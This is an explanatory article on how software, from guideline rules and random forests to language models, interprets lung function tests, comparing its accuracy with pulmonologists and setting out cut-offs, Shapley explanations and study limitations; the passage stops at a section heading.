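# AI-assisted interpretation of lung function tests and the role of the doctor

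## Lung function tests and how doctors read them

AI-assisted interpretation of lung function tests is the use of software to read the results of breathing tests and suggest which disease, if any, explains them. Doctors order these tests, also called pulmonary function tests (PFTs), when a patient is short of breath or has coughed for months, and again later to follow a known disease. The tests produce a page of numbers and curves, which a pulmonologist (a lung specialist) or, in primary care, a general practitioner has usually interpreted to make a diagnosis. Software can now do much of this work, in some studies more accurately than doctors, and people disagree over whether it should read the tests alone, read them alongside a doctor, or only advise a doctor who makes the final diagnosis.

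The European Respiratory Society (ERS) and the American Thoracic Society (ATS) publish joint rules for reading the tests. The current rules are in *ERS/ATS technical standard on interpretive strategies for routine lung function tests* by Stanojevic, Kaminsky and colleagues (2021), which was printed in July 2022 and is usually cited as 2022. They replaced the societies' 2005 rules, *Interpretative strategies for lung function tests* by Pellegrino, Viegi and colleagues.

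### The three tests

Spirometry is the most common lung function test. The patient breathes in as far as possible, seals the lips round a mouthpiece and blows out as hard and as long as possible into a device, then repeats this until the technician has several good blows. The total volume blown out is the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume blown out in the first second is the FEV1. The FEV1/FVC ratio is around 0.8 in healthy adults. Narrowed airways slow the air down more than they reduce its total amount, so the ratio falls. The device also plots the speed of the air against the volume already blown out, and in obstructed lungs this curve sags in the middle.

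Lung volume tests can measure the air that stays in the lungs after the longest possible breath out, which a spirometer cannot. In one method, the patient sits in a sealed cabin and pants gently against a closed shutter, and the pressure changes show how much gas is in the chest. In another, the patient breathes a tracer gas or washes nitrogen out of the lungs, and the technician works out the volume from the concentrations. The most important result is total lung capacity (TLC), the amount of air in the lungs after the fullest breath in. The two methods can give very different results because tracer gas does not reach poorly ventilated parts of the lung. In severe obstruction, this can make TLC look as much as 3 litres too small.

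For the third test, the patient breathes in a mixture containing a trace of carbon monoxide and an inert gas, holds the breath for about ten seconds and breathes out. Carbon monoxide crosses into the blood and binds to haemoglobin much as oxygen does, so the amount that disappears shows how well the lungs pass gas to the blood. This measure is called the diffusing capacity, or DLCO. It drops when disease has destroyed the surface of the air sacs or thickened their walls. Anaemia also lowers it, even when the lungs are healthy, so the reader has to adjust for the patient's haemoglobin.

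### What counts as normal

An FEV1 of 2.4 litres is unremarkable in a man of 80 but alarming in a tall man of 25. Laboratories therefore compare each result with a predicted value, the average for healthy people of the same age, height and sex. The predictions come from equations fitted to measurements of people who have never smoked and have no history of lung disease. Hundreds of these equations exist, and a patient's result can appear to change just because the laboratory switched equations. The 2005 standard recommended one American set of equations for North America and no particular set for Europe. Stanojevic and colleagues recommend the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) equations for everyone. The GLI spirometry equations cover ages 3 to 95.

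How to account for a patient's ancestry remains unsettled. The GLI spirometry equations come in versions for four population groups, plus an averaged one, and the 2022 standard advised choosing by self-reported ancestry. The standard also acknowledged that differences between groups may reflect poverty and environment as much as genes, and that no single equation suits every population. The choice of equation affects the predicted FEV1/FVC ratio much less than the predicted volumes.

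A z-score is roughly the measured value minus the predicted value, divided by the standard deviation among healthy people (the GLI equations also correct for skew). The lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of healthy people, a z-score of -1.645, so one healthy person in twenty falls below it. A result above the limit does not prove health, because someone who has dropped from the 95th percentile to the 10th has lost a lot of lung function but still counts as normal.

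Many doctors learned to treat any result under 80% of the predicted value as abnormal. But results vary more among healthy people at older ages. For FEV1, the 5th percentile is about 81% of predicted at age 10 and about 68% at age 85, so the 80% rule labels many healthy old people as ill.

### Reading a result in order

The first step is to check the quality of the test. A patient who does not fill the lungs, coughs or stops early can produce results that look like disease. *New spirometry recommendations from the Brazilian Thoracic Association* (2024) recommends that readers treat a poor test as uncertain and consider whether technique explains the low values. A poor test can still answer some questions, such as whether a patient has enough lung function to survive surgery. Technicians and doctors judge quality from both the curves and the numbers, and software can now partly automate this.

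Next the reader looks for the pattern, starting with the ratio. If the ratio is below its lower limit, the patient has an obstructive pattern. If the ratio is normal, the reader checks the FVC. A normal FVC then makes restriction, meaning abnormally small lungs, very unlikely. A low FVC only raises suspicion of restriction, which is defined by a low TLC, and fewer than half of people with a low FVC have a low TLC. If both the ratio and TLC are low, the pattern is mixed.

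Some patients have a low FEV1 or FVC but a normal FEV1/FVC ratio and a normal TLC. The standard calls this pattern non-specific, and its cause may be weak effort, early airway disease or early restriction. About two thirds of these patients still had the pattern after three years of follow-up, while doctors diagnosed the others with obstructive or restrictive disease.

In *New software for assessment and interpretation of pulmonary function tests in adults*, Ayed, Acheche and colleagues (2026) used this approach to sort 1,819 Tunisian patients with technically sound tests.

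| Pattern | Rule | Share of patients | Mean FEV1/FVC | Mean TLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All values within limits | 26.0% | 0.81 | 6.01 L |
| Obstructive | Ratio below its limit | 26.4% | 0.56 | 6.24 L |
| Restrictive | TLC below its limit | 25.8% | 0.81 | 3.83 L |
| Mixed | Ratio and TLC both below | 9.4% | 0.59 | 4.08 L |
| Non-specific | FEV1 or FVC low, ratio and TLC normal | 12.4% | 0.80 | 5.48 L |

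The ratio does not distinguish the restrictive group from the normal one. The gap in TLC is somewhat exaggerated, since three quarters of the restrictive group were women and most of the normal group were men.

The third step is grading severity. The 2005 standard graded obstruction in five steps by percentage of predicted FEV1. The 2022 standard has three grades based on z-scores: mild from -1.65 to -2.5, moderate from -2.5 to -4, and severe below -4. The task force based these boundaries on death rates, having found little difference in the risk of death between -1.65 and -2.5. Two males with the same FEV1 of 1.0 litre can have different grades. One with a z-score of -6.8 is severe, while an older one at -3.2 is moderate. The grade describes lung function, and a patient with mild impairment may still be very unwell.

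If the patient repeated spirometry after inhaling a bronchodilator, a drug that relaxes the muscle around the airways, the doctor checks for a response. The current threshold is a rise in FEV1 or FVC of more than 10% of the predicted value. Finally, the doctor combines these results with the patient's history, examination and other tests to make a diagnosis.

### One patient, two cut-offs

An invented patient, a man of 80 who is 175 cm tall, used to smoke and gets breathless on hills. His blows are good. His FEV1 is 2.28 litres before a bronchodilator and 2.38 litres after it. His FVC after the drug is 3.50 litres, so his FEV1/FVC ratio is 2.38 / 3.50 = 0.68.

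Suppose the equations predict an FEV1 of 2.80 litres, an FVC of 3.75 litres and a ratio of 0.75. Stanojevic and colleagues list the lower limits for a man of this age and height as 69.4%, 72.0% and 80.0% of the predicted values. His limits are then about 1.94 litres, 2.70 litres and 0.60, and his results are above all three. The limit for the ratio is 0.15, or 1.645 standard deviations, below the predicted value, so one standard deviation is about 0.09. His ratio is 0.07 below the predicted value, which gives a z-score of about -0.8. Roughly one in five healthy men of his age and height would have a lower ratio. The bronchodilator raised his FEV1 by 0.10 litres, under 4% of the predicted value, which is too little to count as a response. By the 2022 standard, his spirometry is normal.

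By the other accepted rule, he has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking. The Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease (GOLD), whose guidelines many doctors follow, confirms COPD at any age when the ratio after a bronchodilator is below 0.70 and the patient's symptoms and history fit, as his do.

For young people, the standard and the GOLD test disagree in the opposite direction. For a 25-year-old man of the same height, the lower limit is 86.9% of the predicted ratio. If the predicted ratio is 0.84, the limit is 0.73, so a ratio of 0.71 counts as obstruction under the standard but passes the GOLD test.

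The 2022 standard "strongly discouraged" the 0.70 cut-off because the ratio falls with normal ageing, so a fixed cut-off labels too many older people as obstructed and misses some younger ones. But 0.70 is easy to remember and needs no equations, and there is some evidence that not all the extra people it identifies are healthy. Studies cited in *Heterogeneous burden of lung disease in smokers with borderline airflow obstruction* found more emphysema (destruction of the air sacs), hospital admissions and deaths among people below 0.70 but above the lower limit of normal than among people above 0.70. Age may account for part of this difference. In *Subjects with Discordant Airways Obstruction*, people between the two cut-offs were older, were more often male and smoked less than people who were obstructed by both.

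The choice of rule changes how many people are diagnosed with COPD. In the PUMA study, *COPD Underdiagnosis and Misdiagnosis in a High-Risk Primary Care Population*, researchers tested 1,540 patients in four Latin American countries and found 309 with COPD by the 0.70 rule and 226 by the lower limit. For the man of 80, neither rule should decide the diagnosis alone. A low DLCO and emphysema on a scan would make COPD likely whatever his z-score. If both tests were normal, his doctor should check his heart.

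### Why a pattern is not a diagnosis

Stanojevic and colleagues limit interpretation to the pattern and advise against diagnosing a specific disease from lung function tests alone. Obstruction can occur in both COPD and asthma, a disease in which inflamed airways narrow and reopen. Response to a bronchodilator does not reliably distinguish the two. Asthma also varies from day to day, so a patient tested on a good day can have entirely normal spirometry. This is one reason spirometry comes at different points in the two work-ups. In *Digital technologies for applying algorithms to spirometry* (2026), from NICE, which advises England's health service, spirometry is the first test for COPD, but for asthma it comes after a measurement of nitric oxide in the breath and a blood count of eosinophils, a type of white cell.

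Restriction doesn't identify a single disease either. Interstitial lung disease (ILD), which is scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue, shrinks the lungs, but severe obesity and weak breathing muscles also lower TLC. DLCO helps tell these causes apart because scarring usually reduces it. Ayed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software that applied only the societies' rules named the right disease in 38% of cases, compared with 68% when it also used the patient's clinical characteristics. Even pulmonologists looking at identical results often name different diseases.

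### Missed and mistaken diagnoses

Researchers count errors by comparing diagnoses with a reference diagnosis, which the study treats as correct, usually because experts agreed on it after seeing the full medical record. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test or reader identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test or reader identifies as not having it.

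How far to trust a positive reading depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the reader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a reader has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for COPD. Among 1,000 primary care patients, 100 of whom have COPD, the reader correctly identifies 80 and wrongly labels 90 others, so fewer than half of the positive readings are right. In a hospital clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have COPD, the same reader is right in 400 of 450 positive readings.

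Studies of COPD often use spirometry itself as the reference, so the cut-off affects the error rate. Fiore, Ricci and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, pooled seven studies that had applied two cut-offs to the same patients. Spirometry did not confirm 34.0% of COPD diagnoses under the 0.70 rule and 47.5% under the lower limit of normal.

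COPD is often undiagnosed, whichever definition is used. Aaron (2025), in *Early Diagnosis of COPD*, describes a survey of 30,874 adults in 27 countries. It found COPD in 2,995 of them, and 81.4% of those with COPD had no diagnosis. Such surveys pick up mild cases, and in the PUMA study, where 77% of cases defined by the 0.70 rule were undiagnosed, the missed patients tended to have milder obstruction and no breathlessness. The findings of Perret, Yip and colleagues (2023), who reviewed studies of primary care patients, are more worrying for primary care. Among smokers with symptoms, 14% to 26% had COPD on spirometry but no diagnosis in their records.

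Mistaken diagnoses are about as common. Perret and colleagues found no obstruction in 25% to 50% of patients whose primary care records listed COPD. Using the 0.70 rule, Fiore and colleagues found that 45.6% of COPD diagnoses in primary care and 26.1% in hospitals were wrong, and that more than half of the wrongly labelled patients were taking COPD treatment. These patients risk side effects such as pneumonia and a delay in getting the right diagnosis. The estimates vary widely, though. In *Exploring the causes of COPD misdiagnosis in primary care*, an English study, diagnostic review overturned only 206 of 1,458 diagnoses, or 14%. Some patients whose COPD was not confirmed may also have asthma that treatment has brought under control.

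Better reading would not fix all of this, because many patients are diagnosed without a test. *Between-practice variation in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease diagnosis guideline compliance* found that about one patient in three in British general practice records had no spirometry before the diagnosis. When patients are tested, the result may be unusable. Alobaidi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Spirometry in Primary Healthcare*, cites an American study in which only 60% of patients in primary care offices produced spirometry good enough for clinical use, and another study in which 96.5% of traces were adequate. The clearest measure of misreading is from Sweden. *Diagnostic spirometry in COPD is increasing, a comparison of two Swedish cohorts* reports that the share of patients with a doctor's diagnosis of COPD who had spirometry within six months of it rose from 59% in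 2000–2003 to 88% in 2004–2010. Doctors still misinterpreted the ratio in 18% of cases, and did so more often in primary care.

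## How the software gets from measurements to a suggested diagnosis

Software interprets lung function tests in three main ways. Rule-based programs compare each result with cut-offs from a guideline. Machine-learning models derive their own cut-offs and combinations of results from the records of patients doctors have already diagnosed. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take a test report as text or an image and write an interpretation in sentences. Commercial products often mix these methods. In its 2026 guidance, NICE lists EasyOne Connect as purely rule-based, and ArtiQ.Spiro, GoSpiro and LungHealth as combinations of rules and AI.

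### Fixed rules

A rule-based program follows the same steps as a doctor who interprets a test strictly by the rules. A 1983 journal paper describes PUFF, an early program of this type. *Automated Interpretation of Pulmonary Function Tests in Adults with Respiratory Complaints* (Topalovic, Laval and colleagues, 2017) reports that most lung function equipment has built-in software that produces a preliminary reading, but that clinicians had not adopted any of these programs for routine use.

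Programs of this type are good at naming patterns. DrPFT, the software that Ayed and colleagues tested on their Tunisian patients, uses the GLI equations and the lower limits of normal, and can show the user how it reached the pattern. For each of the four patterns it can name, it agreed with a panel of experts on at least 96.3% of the patients the panel had put in that group. The experts were applying the same rules, so this agreement shows that the program applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. DrPFT also has no non-specific category, so it had to give the 226 patients with that pattern another label.

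Two rule-based programs can give different results for the same patient because they use different cut-offs. *Development and evaluation of a computerized algorithm* (Huang, Henriquez and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that extracts the numbers from PDF reports and classifies a ratio below 0.7 as obstruction and a TLC below 80% of predicted as restriction. It would classify the 80-year-old man with a ratio of 0.68 as obstructed, but DrPFT would not. The same conflict can arise in England. NICE's *Algorithms applied to spirometry to support the diagnosis of lung conditions* (2025) notes that NICE guidelines use the 0.7 cut-off, whereas ArtiQ.Spiro follows the ATS and ERS. Doctors who use such a program need to know its cut-offs.

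### Why rules find patterns but miss diseases

The 2005 ATS/ERS rules identify a pattern in the results and then suggest diseases. For example, restriction with a low DLCO points to ILD, while restriction with a normal DLCO points to weak breathing muscles or a chest wall problem. Topalovic and colleagues programmed these rules in 2017, using the 0.7 cut-off for the ratio, and ran them on 968 adults who had come to 33 Belgian hospitals with new respiratory symptoms. Groups of pulmonologists had agreed on each patient's diagnosis after looking at all the tests. The rules gave the right diagnosis in 38% of patients.

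Some of these errors were unavoidable because the rules have no branch for conditions such as obesity or heart failure. Among the 810 patients without such conditions, the rules were right in 46% of cases.

Normal results caused many of the other errors. Of the 968 patients, 60% had a normal pattern, but only a quarter of those were healthy. Asthma was the most common diagnosis, and only 30% of people with asthma had an obstructive pattern on the day of the test. The rules therefore found just 24% of asthma cases. They found 73% of COPD cases, but COPD is easier for them to identify because its definition depends on the ratio.

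The cut-offs were also a problem. The rules gave a label of ILD to 10 of the 13 restricted patients in the neuromuscular group, which also included chest wall disease and lung surgery. Weak muscles stop the test gas from reaching all of the lung, so DLCO falls even though the lung tissue is healthy. The transfer coefficient (KCO) avoids this problem because it is roughly DLCO per litre of lung that the gas reached. None of the neuromuscular patients had a low KCO, compared with 63% of those with ILD. The researchers suggest that the rules' writers chose some measures and thresholds for simplicity. The rules also check one result at a time, so they miss patients whose results are all just within the limits but together indicate disease.

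The researchers then had a computer build a new decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, from the data. An algorithm chose each question and its cut-off to separate the diagnoses as well as possible. The first question was whether DLCO was above 70% of predicted, and the next was about the ratio. Later questions used age, TLC, peak flow and pack-years (packs smoked per day times years of smoking).

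A tree can fit quirks of the patients used to build it, so the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the patients into ten groups, built a tree on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been tested once. The tree was right for 74% of the patients used to build it and for 68% under cross-validation.

The study does not show how much of the gain in accuracy came from patient characteristics such as age and smoking, although later papers, including one by the same group, attribute the rise from 38% to 68% to them. Those two figures are not directly comparable. The 68% comes from 801 patients who were healthy or had one of four common types of disease, and the old rules were right in 46% of those same patients. The algorithm had also chosen new cut-offs, and the researchers had added a separate step to pick out neuromuscular disease, which alone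 raised accuracy from 64% to 68%.

The new tree found 82% of asthma cases, but it often confused healthy people with people whose asthma was not causing obstruction at the time. It also never diagnosed COPD in anyone with a normal DLCO. Some people with COPD do have a normal DLCO, but they were so rare in the data that missing them had little effect on the tree's overall performance.

### The Leuven model

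The group at University Hospital Leuven next trained a model on more patients and more diseases. *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Pulmonologists in the Interpretation of Pulmonary Function Tests* (Topalovic, Das and colleagues, 2019) describes this model, which the company ArtiQ later sold as ArtiQ.PFT. Two of the researchers, Marko Topalovic and Wim Janssens, co-founded ArtiQ and hold shares in it.

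The researchers trained the model on data from 1,430 patients, 851 from the Belgian hospital study and 579 from the Leuven clinic. They chose Leuven patients with established diagnoses, mainly to add uncommon diseases, and left out the few whose diagnosis was in doubt. The training cases were therefore somewhat more clear-cut than those in a real clinic.

For each patient, the model received the results of spirometry, lung volume and diffusing capacity tests as raw values, percentages of predicted values and z-scores, along with age, sex, body mass index and pack-years. It did not receive the curves. Adding a symptom questionnaire score had not improved accuracy, perhaps because cough and breathlessness occur in most lung diseases.

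The model gives a probability for each of eight categories: asthma, COPD, other obstructive disease (such as cystic fibrosis or bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways), ILD, neuromuscular disease, chest deformity, disease of the lung's blood vessels, and healthy. A separate part of the software identifies the pattern by applying the 2005 rules, without machine learning.

The researchers describe each disease as having its own "fingerprint" across the tests. The table gives the median z-scores for six of the eight groups in a later sample of 50 Leuven patients. The groups are very small, so the numbers are only illustrative.

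| Group | Patients | FEV1/FVC | FVC | TLC | DLCO | KCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 0.32 | 0.11 | -0.13 | -0.67 | -0.32 |
| Asthma | 8 | -1.01 | -0.41 | 0.01 | -0.84 | 0.09 |
| COPD | 11 | -2.54 | 0.70 | 1.55 | -2.77 | -2.05 |
| ILD | 10 | 0.85 | -0.97 | -2.54 | -2.91 | -1.09 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 3 | -0.41 | -2.58 | -2.23 | -2.08 | 0.53 |
| Blood vessel disease | 4 | -0.90 | 0.66 | -0.29 | -2.80 | -2.02 |

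Blood vessel disease leaves the airways and lung size almost normal but sharply lowers DLCO and KCO. KCO helps tell ILD from neuromuscular disease, since TLC and DLCO are low in both. The asthma group is within the normal range in every column, so no program could confidently identify most of these patients from lung function alone.

In ten-fold cross-validation, the best version of the model was right in 74% of patients. The researchers then ran it on 136 randomly selected patients at the Leuven lung clinic, and it was right in 76%. The margin of error for a sample that small is about seven percentage points either way, and the patients came from the hospital that had supplied much of the training data. Panels of experts in the Belgian study were right in 77% of cases when they had only the tests and the patient's history, so the researchers thought there was little room for improvement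 without other kinds of test. The model was right in 82% of the sample of 50 that the researchers also gave to 120 pulmonologists.

### How a random forest works

The 2019 paper calls the method only "machine learning". The Health Research Authority's *AI in PRImary Care spirometry for diagnosis of Lung Disease*, a summary of a British study of the software, identifies it as a random forest, which is a large collection of slightly different decision trees. The standard method has four steps.

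1. The algorithm draws a random sample from the training patients, putting each one back after drawing it. Some patients therefore appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all.
2. It grows a decision tree on this sample. At each branch it considers only a few randomly chosen inputs and picks the one, with the cut-off, that best separates the diagnoses.
3. It repeats the first two steps, usually hundreds of times.
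4. A new patient's results go through every tree. Each tree ends at a diagnosis, which counts as one vote, and the share of votes for a disease becomes its probability.

Suppose a forest has 500 trees, and for one patient 300 end at COPD, 120 at asthma, 50 at other obstructive disease and 30 at ILD. The forest then gives COPD a probability of 60%, asthma 24%, other obstructive disease 10% and ILD 6%. COPD is the preferred diagnosis. (Some versions average the proportions of each disease at the ends of the trees instead of counting votes.)

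A single tree is unstable because swapping a few patients in the training data can change its first question and everything below it. The trees in a forest make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. A forest also reduces the effect of sharp cut-offs. With one tree, two patients with DLCO at 69% and 71% of predicted may get different diagnoses. In a forest, the cut-off varies from tree to tree, so a small difference in DLCO usually shifts only some of the votes.

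The probabilities depend on which patients were in the training data. The 2017 sample had 26 patients with neuromuscular or chest wall disease among 968 people, whereas the Leuven clinic alone contributed 176 to the training set. A model trained on such a mixture will tend to overestimate the probability of rare diseases in an ordinary clinic, unless its developers correct for this. A figure of 60% therefore measures how strongly the model favours a disease, and the patient's actual risk may differ.

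### ArtiQ.Spiro and spirometry alone

Most general practices have a spirometer but no equipment for measuring lung volumes or diffusing capacity. ArtiQ.Spiro, now owned by Clario, is the version for these settings. To suggest a diagnosis, it uses spirometry and the basic details needed to calculate predicted values, such as age, sex and height.

According to the Health Research Authority, the developers trained it on the same 1,430 patients, using only their spirometry. They also cut the categories from eight to six: asthma, COPD, ILD, normal lung function, other obstructive disease and "other unidentifiable disease". Doe, El-Emir and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing performance of primary care clinicians in the interpretation of SPIROmetry*, explain that the developers did this because primary care has fewer measurements, and kept the categories most common there. The table of fingerprints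 shows that without DLCO, a patient with blood vessel disease looks much like a healthy person, and that without TLC or KCO, it is hard to tell ILD from weak muscles.

The software has two other parts. One uses guideline rules to name the pattern. The other is a neural network (a model made of layers of simple calculations) that helps to grade the quality of the blows. If the quality is poor, the report still includes an interpretation, with a warning that it may not reflect the patient's lung function. NICE lists the quality and pattern functions for ages 5 to 96, but the suggested diagnosis only for adults.

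The training data are a weak point. All 1,430 patients had their tests in hospital laboratories, where staff are likely to be more skilled than in general practice, and almost all were white. Even with lung volumes and DLCO removed from the data, these patients differ from typical primary care patients, who are more likely to have mild disease or none.

### Shapley values

A doctor can follow a single decision tree but not hundreds of them, so many developers add a method that estimates how much each measurement contributed to a particular result. The Leuven group used Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here, each value is one measurement's share of the difference between the probability for this patient and the average probability across patients.

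The Shapley value of a measurement is the average change in the probability when the model receives that measurement, taken over every possible order of adding the measurements. For measurement i, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other measurements, including the empty set. S contains s of the n measurements. The term v(S) is the average probability when the model has only the measurements in S. Software usually estimates it by filling in the missing measurements with values from other patients. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the measurements in which exactly those in S come before i.

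A hypothetical model might estimate a young smoker's probability of COPD from his low FEV1/FVC ratio, his age and his smoking.

| Facts given to the model | Probability of COPD |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Ratio | 50% |
| Age | 10% |
| Smoking | 25% |
| Ratio and age | 30% |
| Ratio and smoking | 60% |
| Age and smoking | 15% |
| All three | 40% |

With three facts, the weights are 1/3 when the ratio comes first, 1/6 when it follows age alone, 1/6 when it follows smoking alone, and 1/3 when it comes last. The Shapley value of the ratio is:

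1/3 × (50 − 20) + 1/6 × (30 − 10) + 1/6 × (60 − 25) + 1/3 × (40 − 15) = 27.5

By the same calculation, his youth lowers the probability of COPD by 15 percentage points and his smoking raises it by 7.5. With the 27.5-point increase from the low ratio, the total increase is 20 points, from the starting 20% to the final 40%.

With 20 measurements there are more than a million possible sets, so software uses shortcuts or estimates to calculate Shapley values. Lung function results also overlap. For example, FEV1 is part of the FEV1/FVC ratio, so the method may divide the importance between the two and make each look less important than it is. More fundamentally, Shapley values describe the model's calculation. If the model is wrong about a patient, they show what led to the error, and the explanation can still look reasonable.

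### What the doctor sees

*Collaboration between explainable artificial intelligence and pulmonologists*, by Das, Happaerts and colleagues, shows the software's report for a real patient, a 34-year-old man with breathlessness, a cough and sputum. He was 178 cm tall and weighed 74 kg. The report describes him as a heavy smoker, although he had only 10 pack-years.

His ratio was 0.45, far below normal for his age, and his airflow in the middle of the breath was 17% of predicted. His TLC was 98% of predicted, his DLCO 72% and his KCO 101%. So he clearly had obstruction, but the test showed little sign of the lung damage that usually accompanies smoking-related COPD.

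The report gave COPD a probability of 38.5%, other obstructive disease 21.7% and asthma 19.6%. The other five categories shared the remaining 20%. The software always explains the most probable diagnosis, and explains the second if its probability is over 15%, so the doctor received explanations for COPD and other obstructive disease. Asthma had no explanation because it came third, although it was only about two percentage points behind the second.

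Each explanation was a bar chart of the five measurements with the largest Shapley values. Green bars showed evidence for the diagnosis and red bars showed evidence against it. For COPD, the five were KCO, TLC, smoking, age and the ratio. For other obstructive disease, they were DLCO, KCO, smoking, age and mid-breath airflow.

The researchers divided all the values in each chart by the largest one, so the longest bar has a length of 1. In the invented example above, the bars would be 1 for the ratio, −0.55 for age and 0.27 for smoking. This makes the charts easy to read but doesn't show how large the effects are, since the longest bar could stand for 27 percentage points or for two. A doctor should therefore look at the probabilities before the bars.

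COPD was the correct diagnosis. A scan showed emphysema, and the man had been exposed to second-hand smoke as a child. He did not have an inherited shortage of alpha-1 antitrypsin, a protein that protects the lungs. Such a shortage can cause emphysema at a young age. The software had no access to the scan or to his childhood history.

A probability of 38.5% is a weak preference. In the 2019 test on 50 patients, the model's nine wrong suggestions all had probabilities below or barely above 50%. But a correct suggestion can also have a low probability, as this man's did, so a low probability is a reason to order more tests rather than to reject the suggestion. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the bar charts help doctors catch errors, because every doctor in their study who received a suggestion also received the explanation.

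### Language models

A rule-based program or a random forest needs its inputs in fixed fields and can only choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model takes in text, and in some cases images, and generates its answer word by word. A doctor can paste in a report from any laboratory, add the patient's history and ask a follow-up question. Most of these models learned from general text rather than from a table of patients with known diagnoses. A model given only the numbers has no information about the shape of the breathing curve beyond what those numbers capture.

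*SpiroLLM* (Mei, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that takes in the curve itself. A neural network called an encoder first turns the series of airflow measurements into numbers that represent the curve's shape. A second, smaller network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model combines them with the patient's age, sex, height, smoking and spirometry results, and writes a report that states whether the patient has COPD.

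The data came from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. The researchers started with 234,028 people who had usable spirometry, but trained the model on only 14,730 of them. The model learned to imitate reports written by software rather than by specialists. To produce each report, one AI model described a picture of the curve, a program calculated the results, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, combined these with passages from the GOLD guidelines.

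On 1,843 people held out for testing, SpiroLLM had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.898. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with COPD than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version that received the numbers but not the breathing curve scored almost the same, at 0.896. Adding the breathing curve raised sensitivity, the share of COPD cases found, from 78% to 82%, and specificity was over 99% for both versions. The breathing curve helped much more when the researchers removed the main results from the text. SpiroLLM still gave a valid answer every time, with an AUROC of about 0.87, while the text-only version gave a valid answer only 13.4% of the time.

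These scores probably overstate how well SpiroLLM would do in a clinic. Before dividing the data, the researchers removed 3,080 people whose recorded diagnosis clearly contradicted their spirometry. Some of those diagnoses were no doubt wrong, but some of the people removed may have been hard to diagnose, and the test set included none of these patients. People with COPD also made up 45% of the final data, compared with about 5% of the original group.

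The quality scores for the written reports are even weaker evidence, because DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the reference reports and did the grading. For describing the curve, it gave the text-only version 86.5 out of 100 and the version with the curve 85.8. The text-only model must have inferred the shape from the numbers, so a fluent description of a curve does not prove that the model used the curve.

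Lung specialists who reviewed SpiroLLM's reports thought they were generally good and praised their descriptions of the curves. But one report described a patient's obstruction as not fully reversible, although the model had no results from before and after a bronchodilator to compare. A random forest that gives only probabilities could not make this kind of mistake. With a language model, the doctor has to check the diagnosis and also check each sentence of the report against the test.

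## The case for letting the software make the reading

On this view, the software's preferred diagnosis goes into the record as the reading, and no doctor interprets the test. A doctor would still examine the patient, order scans and choose the treatment. Supporters can point out that the software is right more often than the average pulmonologist and always gives the same answer for the same numbers. It also works in a fraction of a second and can run in places that have no lung specialist.

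Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from a 2019 experiment in which Topalovic and colleagues compared the Leuven model with 120 pulmonologists. Reviews still cite it as showing that AI can read these tests better than specialists, although the gap was smaller in later results.

### One program against 120 pulmonologists

The 120 pulmonologists came from 16 hospitals in five European countries, and 88 were established specialists and 32 were in training. Between August and December 2017 each read the same 50 cases, which made 6,000 readings in all. The researchers had picked the 50 patients at random from people who attended the outpatient clinic at University Hospital Leuven that August.

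For each patient, the doctors saw full lung function results, including the curves, and a short history covering smoking, cough, sputum and breathlessness. They chose one of four patterns and one of nine diagnostic categories (the software's eight plus "other"), and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The software received the same numerical results and a few patient details, but no curves. Three experienced Leuven clinicians had agreed on the reference diagnosis after reviewing the whole record, including what happened to the patient later.

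On average, the 120 doctors' choice of pattern matched the 2005 rules in 74.4% of cases, with individual scores from 56% to 88%. The software matched the rules every time. The doctors' diagnoses were right in 44.6% of cases on average, with individual scores from 24% to 62%. The software, which took 0.2 seconds, was right in 82% of cases, or 41 patients compared with 31 for the best doctor.

Each row of the table shows how the software labelled the patients with one reference diagnosis. The last column gives the share of the doctors' readings of those patients that were correct.

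| Reference diagnosis | Asthma | COPD | Other obstructive | Neuro-muscular | Chest deformity | ILD | Blood vessel | Healthy | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma (8) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| COPD (11) | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Other obstructive (4) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34% |
| Neuromuscular (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
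| Chest deformity (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| ILD (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 44% |
| Blood vessel (4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 55% |
| Healthy (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 71% |

Topalovic and colleagues write that the software had higher sensitivity than the doctors in all eight categories. Their tables show one exception, the category "other obstructive disease", in which the doctors identified 34% of patients and the software identified 25%.

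Six of the software's nine errors were close to the correct diagnosis. It confused one airway disease with another in four cases and mistook a chest deformity for muscle weakness in two. The other three errors are more worrying. The software called two patients healthy when one had asthma and the other had ILD, which could end the search for a cause, and it labelled a patient with blood vessel disease as having COPD.

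The doctors also confused similar diseases, but this explains only part of the gap. If the three airway diseases count as one category, and neuromuscular disease and chest deformity as another, the doctors' accuracy rises to about 61% and the software's to 94%. The doctors also missed disease altogether, calling the patient healthy in 41% of their readings of patients with asthma.

### How much doctors disagree

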